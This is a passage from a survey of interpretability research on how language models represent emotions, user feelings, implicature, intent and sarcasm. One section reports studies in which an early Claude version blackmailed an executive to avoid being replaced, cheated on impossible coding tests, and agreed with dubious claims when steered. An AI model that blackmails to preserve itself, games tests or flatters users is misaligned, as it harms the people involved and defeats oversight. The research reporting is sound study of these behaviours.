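In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) found the same confusion in Qwen3 and Llama models of up to eight billion parameters. Their probes separated most emotions fairly well, but anger and disgust overlapped in all four models they mapped.

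Surprise had some of the strongest and most concentrated features but still got the lowest score, so weak, scattered features can't be the whole explanation. A likelier problem is that the surprise features also activate on joyful texts (r = 0.30). Amplifying the surprise features made the models worse at recognising nearly every emotion. Amplifying the disgust features raised the F1 score for disgust from about 0.4 to 0.6 and left most other scores unchanged.

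Shu and colleagues then trained one multiplier for each selected feature, which raised the average F1 score for disgust to 0.68 and the average for all six emotions from 0.60 to 0.70. When they removed texts containing words or two-word phrases strongly associated with a label, the same multipliers raised the six-emotion average from 0.54 to 0.65. The features therefore respond to more than those words and phrases.

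Some of the overlap between anger and disgust may be real, since a disgusted writer is often angry too. It is unclear how far the features represent the writer's feeling. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the earliest features changed fewer than 20% of correct answers, while removing those in the last layers changed about 80%. Features that matter most just before the model writes "fear" may partly represent the word it is about to write.

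### Effects on choices and behaviour

To test whether Claude uses its emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues first studied its preferences. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked Claude to choose between the activities in every possible pair. They used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players get from their wins and losses. Claude tended to prefer activities that more strongly activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and to reject those that more strongly activated the "hostile" vector (r = −0.74).

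For half of the activities, the researchers then added an emotion vector to the activations on only the words describing the activity. The "blissful" vector raised these activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had been choosing an activity half the time, it would now choose it 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. Across the 35 vectors tested, the size of each vector's effect closely followed its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

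This is good evidence that the vectors can influence choices, but it doesn't show that Claude chooses what would make it feel good. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words "format data into tables" may make the activity itself seem more pleasant, as a cheerful adjective would. The effect could also come mostly from valence, because the test compares preference with dislike.

Experiments on Claude's behaviour distinguish specific emotions from valence, the scale from pleasant to unpleasant. In one, an early version of Claude played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the length of a typical activation raised the rate to 72%. Adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to 0%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. Steering towards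 "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, which valence alone can't explain.

The results were similar when Claude had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could satisfy. Increasing the strength of the "desperate" vector from −10% to +10% raised the share of runs in which Claude cheated from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the steered model cheated even though its written reasoning showed no obvious sign of desperation. So the vector can affect what the model does without making its text sound desperate.

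Steering also changed how Claude responded to people. When the researchers added "loving", Claude encouraged a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future. When they subtracted it, Claude rejected the idea more bluntly than usual. Adding "happy" or "calm" also made Claude more likely to agree with dubious claims, while subtracting either made it harsher.

### The user's feeling and the tone of the reply

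When a happy message gets a happy reply, an active "happy" vector could represent the emotion of either. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight messages whose tone should differ from that of a suitable reply. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. In another, the user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. Each message ends with "What do you think?"

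The emotion scores at the full stop just before that question had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The "loving" score rose substantially at the colon for all eight messages, whatever the user had expressed.

They then let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the scores over them. These averages correlated more strongly with scores at the colon (0.87) than with scores at the user's full stop (0.59). Claude's activations therefore already contain a good deal of information about the reply's tone before it writes the first word.

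The 0.59 and the 0.11 probably come from different sets of scores, so the figures shouldn't be combined. If all three correlations came from the same scores, the third could be as low as 0.11 only if the reply's scores were almost exactly a weighted sum of the other two.

The low correlation is also partly a result of the design, because the researchers chose messages in which the two tones should differ. The correlation shows that the two positions carry different emotional information, but not that the information at the full stop is the user's feeling, because a reckless investment is a dangerous situation however cheerfully the user describes it.

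Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, isolated the tone of the reply by a different method. They wrote 480 short descriptions of events, with good, neutral and bad outcomes for each situation. They gave each description to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct six times, each time with an instruction to reply in a different emotion, so the model might have to answer good news with anger. They then subtracted the average of the six activations for an event from each one, which removes the event's contribution and leaves only what the instruction changed. The resulting directions concern the emotion the model is about to express and contain almost nothing about how the user feels.

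When Wang and colleagues added these directions to the model without instructing it to express an emotion, it replied with the intended emotion 91% of the time on new events. They then identified the MLP neurons and attention heads that contributed most to each direction, and combined about ten per sublayer into what they call an emotion circuit. Stimulating the circuit produced the intended emotion 99.65% of the time, compared with 99% when they asked the model for the emotion. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and was told to consider their tone and not whether the events were good or bad.

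The evidence that the model normally depends on these neurons is weaker. Removing just two to four of them per layer sharply reduced the model's score along the emotion direction. But Wang and colleagues had chosen the neurons because they pushed activations along that direction, so removing them would almost certainly lower the score.

In another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the steering produced happiness and surprise in over 92% of cases, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust in under 5%. The model could still express all six emotions when instructed to, succeeding 84% to 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model harder to steer towards negative emotions, but they didn't test this.

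Training Claude as an assistant affects the tone of its replies. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same vectors to score the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not had this training, and the final version, which had. At the colon before the reply, the two versions' scores correlated at 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. The training raised scores for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lowered them for "playful" and "enthusiastic". When a user called the model "basically perfect", the base version replied that it was flattered, while the final version said that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

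Models therefore seem to learn much of how they represent emotions by predicting human text, and assistant training seems to change when those representations become active. This assumes that a vector means the same thing before and after assistant training.

### One vector, many people

Claude has a single "desperate" vector for itself and everybody else. In the blackmail scenario, the vector became active when the model read an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep his affair secret, and again when the model reasoned about its own replacement. One has to look at where in the text a vector is active to know whose emotion it represents.

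A model can represent two people's emotions separately. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 texts that each describe two people feeling different emotions and then mention both people again. When a text referred back to a calm friend as "her", the activation of the "calm" vector was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. Claude had apparently linked each emotion to a person and retrieved it at the next mention.

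The surrounding text also affects how active the vectors are. When a user wrote that they were not feeling an emotion, that emotion's vector was active at the emotion word in early layers, just as it was when they wrote that they felt it. By the late layers, its score in the negated version had dropped almost to zero. This change took several layers, as it did for the sentiment direction in GPT-2 small.

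In another pair of messages, a user says their marriage has been going well in one and badly in the other, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the late layers, "happy" stayed higher in the first message throughout the description of the party, and especially at the colon before the reply.

All these experiments used vectors made from stories. To separate two speakers more directly, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, each with a randomly chosen emotion. They then made four sets of vectors, representing the person's emotion and the AI's emotion during the person's turns and during the AI's turns.

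The emotion vectors depended on whether the emotion was the speaker's or the listener's, not on whether it was the person's or the AI's. The vector for the person's emotion during the person's turn had nearly the same direction as the vector for the AI's emotion during the AI's turn. The vectors for the listener's emotion were also similar whether the listener was the person or the AI. But the speaker's and listener's vectors were nearly perpendicular, so one could vary with little effect on the other. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with ordinary names gave the same pattern. The vectors made from stories were closer to the speaker's vectors than to the listener's.

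The separate encoding for the listener is the part of the study closest to a reader's response. While Claude processes Maya's words, it might hold information about Tom in these other directions. However, the researchers assigned each speaker one emotion for the whole dialogue, so a listener labelled as sad kept that label whatever the other speaker said. The vectors may therefore record the listener's general mood and not the effect of a particular sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues did find signs that the vectors also include how the current speaker might react to the other's emotion, but a speaker's reaction to an emotion is still different from a reader's response to a message.

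### A cheerful message about an overdose

One experiment separates what a writer feels from what the writer's situation calls for. A user tells Claude "I feel really great right now", says they just took the painkiller Tylenol and "all my pain is gone!", and asks for help getting more. The dose is a safe 1,000 mg in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. The messages are otherwise identical, so the user is equally cheerful in both.

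The early layers showed no clear difference in emotion at the digit that differs. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector became more active for the dangerous dose. This increase appeared on the user's own words, before the reply, and was largest at the colon where the reply begins.

A related test used a message about taking Tylenol for back pain and varied only the number of milligrams. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, reports that "afraid" rose and "calm" fell as the dose became more dangerous. Emotional vocabulary can't explain these changes, so Claude has to combine the number with the name of the drug.

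The user's stated feeling can't explain the rise in "terrified" either. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the rise as an assessment of the situation. They think the vector reflects the danger the user is in when it is measured on the user's words, and that at the colon it also reflects preparation for a worried reply. The researchers measured the scores in the back-pain test at the colon, and Anthropic's summary describes those scores as tracking "Claude's reaction" to the scenario. Both descriptions could be right, since they apply to different tokens.

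The rise could also represent how a reader would react. A friend who read the message and understood the dose would be alarmed, and Claude has learned from much text in which people react to such news. But the message has no reader apart from Claude, so the experiment can't show whether the rise represents a reader's alarm or the danger that would cause it.

Adding a reader would help show what "terrified" tracks. Suppose the user sends the message to a sister who is a nurse, or to a small child who has never heard of Tylenol. The danger is the same in both cases, but only the nurse would be frightened by the number. If "terrified" were equally active for both, it would be tracking the danger, whereas if it were much weaker for the child, it would be tracking the reader, or at least what the reader knows.

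A different change, asking Claude to translate the message into French without commenting on it, could help separate the assessment of danger from the preparation of a reply. Claude would have no reason to sound worried in a translation, so a vector that only prepared the reply's tone should stay low on the user's words, while one that represented danger might still rise. Timing alone can't distinguish the two, because Claude could begin preparing a worried reply as soon as it reads the dose.

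Alternatively, the vector may represent what the user will feel later. In stories, a character who cheerfully takes a dangerous dose is often terrified a few sentences later. A model trained to predict text could associate the message with that later fear, even without representing a reader or its own reply.

Interpreting the "terrified" vector as an assessment of danger currently requires the fewest assumptions. The experiment only recorded the vector, so it doesn't show whether the vector contributes to Claude's warning. Testing that would require removing the vector while Claude reads the message and checking whether Claude still tells the user to get help.

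### Does the user's emotion persist?

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors in Claude represent the emotion that matters for the current or upcoming text. They also looked for a lasting emotional state, like that of a person who receives terrible news and is still upset while reading the next, unrelated email, but didn't find one. Anthropic explains that when Claude writes a story, the vectors represent the character's emotions and may return to representing Claude's own when the story ends.

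Zhang and Zhong seem to report the opposite. They gave Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B messages expressing one of six emotions or none, and let each model write a reply of up to 512 tokens. They then trained a probe to recover the message's emotion from a single token's activation and its position in the reply. The probe could detect the user's emotion hundreds of tokens into the reply. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded much sooner.

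However, the reply itself provides clues to the user's emotion. If it is still offering condolences after 200 tokens, almost any activation in it could suggest that the user was sad. Zhang and Zhong similarly explain the long persistence of negative emotions by the assistant's sustained calming or sympathetic tone. Qwen3-4B's replies to angry messages expressed anger only 18% of the time, but an effort to calm the user down is also a clue that the user was angry.

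The labels are also a problem, because another Qwen model supplied them. The paper's example of a sad message is "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" The probe may have learned some of the labelling model's mistakes along with the emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues used a stricter test. They trained a linear probe to recognise which of 15 emotions a speaker had, using dialogues in which the emotion might be irrelevant to what the speaker was saying. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

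| The speaker's emotion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expressed naturally | 71% |
| Hidden | 76% |
| Not expressed, while discussing a neutral topic | 39% |
| Not expressed, while writing a story | 76% |
| Not expressed, while discussing other people | 83% |

They concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues, although these figures alone could have supported a claim to have found a persistent emotional state. On ordinary documents, the probe was barely active, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. Zhang and Zhong report no comparable test of their persistence probe on other kinds of text.

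The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Zhang and Zhong asked whether an activation in the reply contains any information about the user's original emotion, and their nonlinear probe could use a different pattern at each position. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a single linear representation that stays active for as long as a character has an emotion, even when the emotion is irrelevant. A model can carry information about the user's emotion without having a representation of that kind.

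The model can use attention to look up the emotion in the user's message whenever it affects the next word, so it doesn't need to carry the emotion from token to token. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a lasting emotional state, if one exists, may be stored this way, or in a nonlinear pattern that their linear probe would miss.

A direct comparison would use one model and a reply whose content reveals nothing about the user. For example, a user could mention that they have just been fired, then ask for the first 50 prime numbers and nothing else. If a probe could still recover the user's emotion at the fortieth prime, the reply's wording couldn't be the reason. If the probe relied on a direction that also works in other conversations, the result would be evidence for the persistent state that Sofroniew and colleagues failed to find. If the probe stopped working when researchers blocked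 attention from the numbers to the opening message, the model would have been retrieving the emotion from that message at each number.

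## Do models encode what a speaker means beyond the literal words?

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker means by saying it. The sentence "Jo ate some of the cake" is literally true even if Jo ate the whole cake, but most listeners conclude that some is left. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature, because the speaker conveys it without saying it.

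*Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) describes how a listener who hears "Jo ate some of the cake" infers that Jo didn't eat all of it. "Some" and "all" belong to a scale on which "all" is more informative, so a cooperative speaker who knew that Jo had finished the cake would have said "all". The speaker can withdraw this inference, called a scalar implicature, without contradiction by adding "In fact, Jo ate all of it", but adding "In fact, Jo ate none of it" would contradict the first sentence.

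Tom has to work out both the implicature of Maya's message and her communicative intent, which is what she is trying to achieve by sending it. Someone who says that Jo ate some of the cake might be complaining about Jo or offering a slice of what remains, and the implicature is the same in both cases.

### From "some" to "not all"

Jeretič and colleagues built IMPPRES, a collection of more than 25,000 sentence pairs, to test whether language models draw such conclusions. It includes 7,200 pairs about scales such as "some" and "all". For each pair, a model classifies the first sentence as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither. Read literally, "Jo ate some of the cake" neither implies nor contradicts "Jo didn't eat all of the cake", but a reader who draws the implicature would say that the first implies the second.

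BERT had learned this task from MultiNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, and it reliably treated "some" as implying "not all". MultiNLI contained few direct examples of such inferences. When three specialists examined 200 of its pairs, at least two of them agreed on an implicature in only three pairs, none of which depended on a scale of weaker and stronger words. But BERT also treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, although a speaker who says "or" often suggests "not both". It had apparently learned something about "some" without learning a general rule about why speakers choose weaker words.

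IMPPRES tests a model's answers, whereas Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, examined final-layer activations. They compared the activation for each of 198 sentences, such as "Some information should be secret," with the activations for a version that began "Not all" and one that began "Possibly all". The "Not all" version's activation was more similar to the original's for 170 sentences in BERT and 145 in GPT-2.

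This is weak evidence that the models encode the implicature that "some" means "not all", because the word "possibly" may itself move a sentence's activation away from that of any plainer sentence. Listeners drop the implicature in some contexts, so one could put the same "some" sentence in such a context and check whether its activation moves towards that of the "possibly all" sentence.

Cho and Kim did vary the context in a second experiment, but they measured the models' predictions. In GPT-2, the median surprisal (the negative logarithm of a probability) of an answer with "some" was 6.33 bits after a question with "all" and 6.09 bits after a question with "any", where the listener doesn't need the implicature. That difference makes the answer about 15% less probable after "all". Cho and Kim compare it to the extra effort people make to work out an implicature, but it could also arise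 because questions with "any" often get answers with "some". BERT showed no significant difference.

### What the sender wants from a reply

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for communicative intent in the activations of chat models. In each message, the sender shares something they have made and wants the model either to recognise it as an achievement or to evaluate it critically. The two versions end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now.", and differ only in their opening. In one, the sender says they rarely share their work but are proud of this piece. In the other, they ask the model to be blunt because they want to hear about any flaws before they publish.

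Kwon combined 60 objects with eight wordings of each intent to make 120 messages, and recorded the activation at the last token before the model's reply. Kwon trained a linear probe on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on messages that used the eighth. A classifier that only counted words was right 48% of the time, about as often as guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 36 layers, the probe's accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24.

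The probe also reached 100% in five other chat models from the Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Llama families, and 99% in the base versions of two of the models. The models therefore didn't need assistant training to encode the distinction, which fits the argument that predicting text can lead a model to track what people want.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the messages use only eight pairs of wordings, so they provide far fewer than 120 independent tests. Word counts are also an easy baseline to beat, because a classifier that uses them treats "flaws" and "criticism" as unrelated.

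In the original messages, only the senders who want an evaluation make an explicit request, so the probe could have been detecting requests in general. Kwon therefore rewrote the other messages to include requests, such as "please just celebrate this with me". In four models, the probe was still about 90% to 100% accurate, compared with 69% for word counts. The activations evidently carry information about what the sender has asked for. But the senders say what they want, so this experiment doesn't test whether a model encodes meaning beyond the literal words.

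### When the sender doesn't state the intent

Another set of messages comes closer to Grice's distinction. The sender says either that the object is a birthday present for their mother or that it is going in their portfolio, but never mentions wanting praise or criticism. Most people would expect the first sender to want appreciation and the second to want scrutiny. Across the six models, the probe identified the implied intent with 87% to 95% accuracy. Word counts alone predicted it with 65% accuracy, so vocabulary partly indicates the intent.

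Messages about birthday presents are also warmer than messages about portfolios. To separate intent from warmth, Kwon wrote four groups of messages, pairing each of two intents with a warm and a neutral context. A probe trained to identify intent in the warm messages was then tested on the neutral ones, where guessing would be 50% accurate. It was 83% accurate in Qwen-3B but only 63% accurate in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on the neutral messages and tested on the warm ones were 75% to 80% accurate.

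These results show that the probe detects more than warmth, though the evidence from one of the two tests is weak in Llama. Kwon also reports that the directions for intent and warmth are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08 to 0.16. This adds little evidence, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

Another possible confound, besides warmth, is that the probe partly distinguishes family life from professional life. One could test for this by keeping the setting the same and reversing what the sender wants. For example, if a jury has already accepted the portfolio piece, the sender probably wants congratulations. If the birthday present is for a mother who restores antiques and will notice every loose joint, the sender may want criticism.

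In a third contrast, the sender describes a difficulty, and the context implies that they want either someone to listen or a solution. With 40 messages for each intent, the probe was 71% to 86% accurate across the six models, compared with 57% for word counts. This is better evidence of inference than the perfect scores, because the sender never states the intent and the vocabulary reveals little of it.

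### Encoding an intent without acting on it

The models often gave feedback that senders hadn't asked for. When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen-3B replied suitably only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unsolicited feedback or help, even though the probe had identified the intent perfectly in the same model. Kwon describes this as a gap between representing an intent and acting on it.

As with phrase boundaries in BERT, information that a probe can read may not affect the model's output. Here the later layers may give more weight to the general tendency to offer help that chat models learn in training.

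Kwon tested whether steering towards recognition would close the gap. The table shows how often each model gave a suitable reply to the 60 messages whose senders wanted recognition.

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

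Only the first three models had a clear gap. Qwen2.5-32B, which Kwon didn't steer, gave suitable replies 78% of the time. The larger Qwen models did better than the smaller ones, but Mistral-7B did better than both, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

Even the models with a gap used the sender's intent in their replies, though less than they could have. The two smaller Qwen models offered feedback on 77% and 80% of the messages whose senders asked for it, but on only 35% and 40% of those whose senders wanted recognition.

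The gap also helps separate two properties in the table at the start. Kwon recorded activations just before the reply, where they could reflect either what the sender wants or what the model is about to write. If they had reflected only the planned reply, the probe should have failed when the model was about to offer unwanted feedback, but it didn't. The activations could still encode what kind of reply would be appropriate, which is hard to distinguish from the sender's intent when the message is addressed to the model. Maya's message to Tom would separate the two better, since Maya wants nothing from the chatbot.

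Kwon found that prompting can improve a model's replies without steering. A prompt that spelled out the intent raised Qwen-3B's rate of suitable replies from 65% to 93%, about the same as with steering. A vaguer instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the rate to 45%. Kwon thinks the model took this as permission to help.

### What the steering experiments establish

In Qwen-3B, the difference-of-means direction at layer 24 didn't change the replies, even though the probe at that layer was perfect. The direction that did change them came from the weights of a probe at layer 30. Kwon changed both the method and the layer, and didn't test which change mattered.

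The intervention was also strong. To reach 98%, Kwon added a vector as long as the average activation at that layer, though only at the last token. A vector half as long raised the rate to 82%, and one 1.5 times as long made the replies incoherent. Sofroniew and colleagues sharply changed Claude's behaviour with vectors only 5% to 10% as long as a typical activation. A vector as long as Kwon's is more likely than a shorter one to produce activations that never occur on ordinary text.

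To check whether the specific direction mattered, Kwon steered the models' replies to 24 messages towards "evaluate" and towards "recognise", then counted the replies that offered feedback. In Qwen-3B, 17 did so when steered towards "evaluate" and 3 when steered towards "recognise", a difference of 14. The differences for 48 random directions of the same length centred near zero, but the largest was 13. In Qwen-7B, the learned direction produced a difference of 16 and the best random direction 15. The learned direction therefore beat every random one in both models, but by only one reply in each. For messages about difficulties, some random directions had larger effects than the learned direction, so Kwon reports that steering test as a failure.

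Steering towards "recognise" also suppressed feedback that the sender had requested. The share of requests for evaluation that received feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. This would be expected if steering made the model treat the sender as someone who wants recognition, but also if it simply stopped the model from giving feedback.

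Kwon prefers the first explanation because the steering direction is nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.09 to 0.13) to a direction that separates replies with feedback from those without it. But as with warmth, a low cosine is the default in such a large space, and Kwon notes that the feedback direction was a noisy estimate. A more informative test would look for an effect of the intent that has nothing to do with feedback. For example, one could steer the model while it completes the sentence "The person who wrote this was hoping for". If the direction represents intent, the completion should change.

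Human judges also found an effect on replies, so it doesn't just reflect Kwon's scoring method, which used a list of phrases that offer feedback. Three people, including Kwon, independently judged a sample of 60 replies without knowing which came from a steered model. By majority vote, steering raised the rate of suitable replies from 71% to 100%. In Qwen-3B, however, the effect faded in longer replies. When Kwon raised the limit from 45 to 100 tokens, the difference between the two steering directions shrank from 14 to 4, and at least one random direction had a larger effect. The effect persisted in Qwen-7B, where the difference was 14 at the longer length and remained 14 when Kwon ignored the first sentence of every reply, so steering had changed more than the opening.

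Kwon also tested where in the model the intent starts to affect the reply. Steering Qwen-3B at layer 24 had almost no effect, while steering at layer 28 made every reply suitable. In Llama, the probe was 99% accurate by layer 10, and steering there raised the rate of suitable replies from 57% to 77%, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Features that a model uses normally may also tend to become readable at earlier layers than those where steering works. Kwon acknowledges this but had no such feature for comparison, so the ordering can't show where the smaller models go wrong.

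These results come from one independent researcher, Kwon, who wrote the templates and most of the tests. The probe and the steering direction also worked on 23 less uniform messages, such as one from someone who had just reached six months sober, but Kwon wrote those too. For Qwen-3B and Llama, Kwon chose the steering settings on half of the objects and confirmed the effect on the other half. For the other four models, Kwon chose the layer and measured the effect on the same messages. The finding that these models encode what a sender has asked for is fairly secure, but it is less certain that they encode an unstated intent along one general direction.

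### Equally accurate probes can pick out different texts

Rhetorical questions also have a purpose that differs from their form. "Who would ever agree with this?" looks like a request for information but usually serves as criticism. Yao and colleagues used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit. Annotators had labelled each question as rhetorical or information-seeking, so the labels record how a reader interpreted the writer's purpose.

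Probes trained on one collection reached an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 on the other but ranked the same texts differently. A small example shows how two equally accurate probes can rank texts differently.

Take eight questions. A and B are rhetorical questions in long arguments, C and D are sarcastic quips, and E to H are genuine. Two probes rank them from most to least rhetorical:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
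|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on arguments | A | B | E | F | C | D | G | H |
| Probe trained on quips | C | D | E | F | A | B | G | H |

There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to pair a rhetorical question with a genuine one. In the first ranking, A and B each rank above all four genuine questions, while C and D each rank above only G and H. That makes 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 correct pairs, and an AUROC of 12/16 = 0.75. The second ranking has the same AUROC, but its top two questions are both different.

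Yao and colleagues measured this kind of overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of texts on both lists by the number on at least one. The index for the top fifths was often below 0.2, so the two lists shared less than a third of their texts. Random lists would share a fifth, which gives an index of 0.11. The bottom fifths agreed more, with an index of 0.3 to 0.4. The directions themselves had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to 0.4.

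Low overlap between the probes' top-ranked questions doesn't prove that they detect different kinds of rhetorical question. About 63% of the Reddit questions are rhetorical. Suppose two probes agree perfectly on which ones these are and rank them all above the genuine questions, but order the questions within each group at random. A question in one probe's top fifth then has a 20/63, or 32%, chance of being in the other's, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.32/(2 − 0.32) = 0.19. The same calculation gives 0.37 for the bottom fifth. Both values are close to what Yao and colleagues found.

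The Twitter results are harder to explain this way. Only 47% of those questions are rhetorical, so the calculation predicts slightly more overlap at the top (0.27) than at the bottom (0.23). But Yao and colleagues report less overlap at the top for both collections. They suggest that genuine questions resemble one another more than rhetorical questions do.

The contrast between long arguments and short quips is some evidence that the probes differ systematically. The top 1% of Reddit texts, about ten texts at most, averaged 189 tokens when ranked by the Reddit direction and 126 when ranked by the Twitter direction. Both averages are more than twice the 58.5-token average for all the Reddit texts, so the Twitter direction doesn't simply favour short texts.

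In a steering experiment, Yao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the context for each of 400 Twitter questions and asked it to write a follow-up question. Adding the difference-of-means direction made the questions more rhetorical. GPT-5.1 rated how rhetorical they were on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average reached about 7 for several layers at the highest steering strengths. The direction can therefore affect how the model writes questions, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it to interpret questions written by someone else.

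Kwon's warmth test shows a pattern similar to these transfer results. A probe identified intent perfectly within the warm messages and within the neutral ones, but in Llama a probe trained on the warm messages was only 63% accurate on the neutral ones. A model can separate the two intents in every setting without using the same direction each time. "Wanting recognition" may cover several things people want when they share good news, just as "rhetorical" covers both an argument and a joke.

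### Looking for many pragmatic features at once

Researchers can search the features of a sparse autoencoder for ones that match a linguistic phenomenon, instead of training a probe for each property. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that they don't simply examine individual neurons because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. This can happen because a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these concepts.

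*Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models* (Jing and Yao, 2025) searches for features in six areas of language: phonetics, phonology, morphology, syntax, semantics and pragmatics. It uses sentence pairs that differ as little as possible apart from the phenomenon being studied, along with counterfactual versions of sentences. *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues) presents the approach as a general framework for studying how models process language.

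The method scores features with two indices. Feature Representation Confidence measures how well a feature captures a phenomenon, and Feature Intervention Confidence measures how well changing the feature controls the phenomenon in the model's output. For example, a feature that is active when "Could you close the window?" is a request, but inactive when it is a question about someone's strength, would probably score high on the first index. If strengthening the feature made the model write more indirect requests, it would probably score high on the second too.

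Two indices are useful because a feature that detects a phenomenon may not control it, as AXBENCH showed for directions in general. But even if a feature scored high on both, the model might not normally rely on it. Pragmatics is also a broad category. A feature that responds to phrases like "by the way" could count as pragmatic, though the model could recognise them without working out anyone's intentions. Linking a pragmatic feature to implicature would require sentence pairs with the same wording in different contexts.

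### Sarcasm and irony

Much of the work on sarcasm and irony tests only what models answer. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (2025) examines how well models detect irony without task-specific examples, and *Nek Minit* (2025) uses prompts to help them detect and explain sarcasm in Australian and Indian English. A correct answer shows that a model can classify text when asked, but not what its activations encode when the prompt doesn't ask about sarcasm.

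In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined activations so that a robot's face could change expression while a language model was still writing. They averaged the model's output vectors for 50 pleasant words and subtracted the average for 50 unpleasant words. They then used the resulting direction to score each token's valence from −1 to 1.

To test whether this score depended on context, they wrote 200 sets of three short texts based on a collection of sarcastic messages. Each text describes a situation and then quotes a remark.

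| Version | Situation | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | Bad | Positive |
| Sincere | Good | The same positive words |
| Literal complaint | Bad | Negative |

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the valence score at the end of the sarcastic version was 0.19 lower on average than at the end of the sincere version, although the remark was identical in both. The score at the main positive word in the remark, such as "well", was 0.22 lower. The sarcastic version and the literal complaint had similar scores, differing by less than 0.15, in 81.5% of the sets. Llama-3.2-3B gave similar results.

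The model scores sarcastic praise much like a complaint, but a score that reflected only the situation would show the same pattern, because the sarcastic version and the complaint both describe something bad. Liu and colleagues conclude only that the score reflects context as well as words, and their data support that.

A fourth version could separate sarcasm from bad circumstances. In it, Maya comes home to the same smoky kitchen but finds that Tom has carried her cat to safety. She says, "You've outdone yourself this time", and means it. The model's score should stay low if it follows the situation, but rise to about the level of ordinary praise if it follows Maya's attitude.

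The choice of direction causes another problem, because the model uses the same output vectors to predict its next word. A final-layer activation that lies further towards the pleasant words makes those words more likely to come next, so a low score after a sarcastic "well" may mean that the model is predicting an unpleasant continuation. Measuring valence in the middle layers would reduce this problem but not remove it.

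Valence alone also can't represent everything that matters about sarcasm. *Beyond the Literal* (2026) describes a system for interpreting memes, which adds a component to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. The component describes emotion along two axes. When the researchers replaced these with valence alone, a single positive–negative axis, the component confused sarcasm with sincere praise. Removing the component reduced accuracy at classifying emotion by 14.9% on posts whose apparent sentiment contradicted the intended one. Telling sarcasm from sincere praise is therefore useful to a system that interprets memes, but the researchers trained the component to do this, so the result doesn't show that the original model encodes sarcasm.

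### Metaphor and politeness

Tests of metaphor also need matched wording. Jing and colleagues mention recognising and producing metaphors among the abilities whose internal mechanisms remain unclear. A feature that is active on "My lawyer is a shark" might represent the metaphor, or it might respond to the unusual combination of lawyers and sharks. "He's a shark" would be a better test sentence because it can describe either a ruthless lawyer or a character in an animated film. If the model's activations encode what the speaker means, they should differ between these two uses at the word "shark", and the activation for the lawyer should be closer to the one for "He's ruthless" than to the one for "He's a fish".

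The main difficulty in testing for politeness is separating it from formality. Du and colleagues found that models encode complaints differently depending on whether the tone is formal or casual, but a formal message can be insulting and a casual one considerate. Politeness also depends on the relationship between the people involved. "Send me the file by noon" is normal between close colleagues but may be rude from a new intern to a director. If two messages differ only in who is writing to whom, a probe that distinguishes them can't be relying on the wording of the request. It would still have to work for pairs of people who weren't in its training data, because otherwise it might only have learned to label messages from interns as rude.

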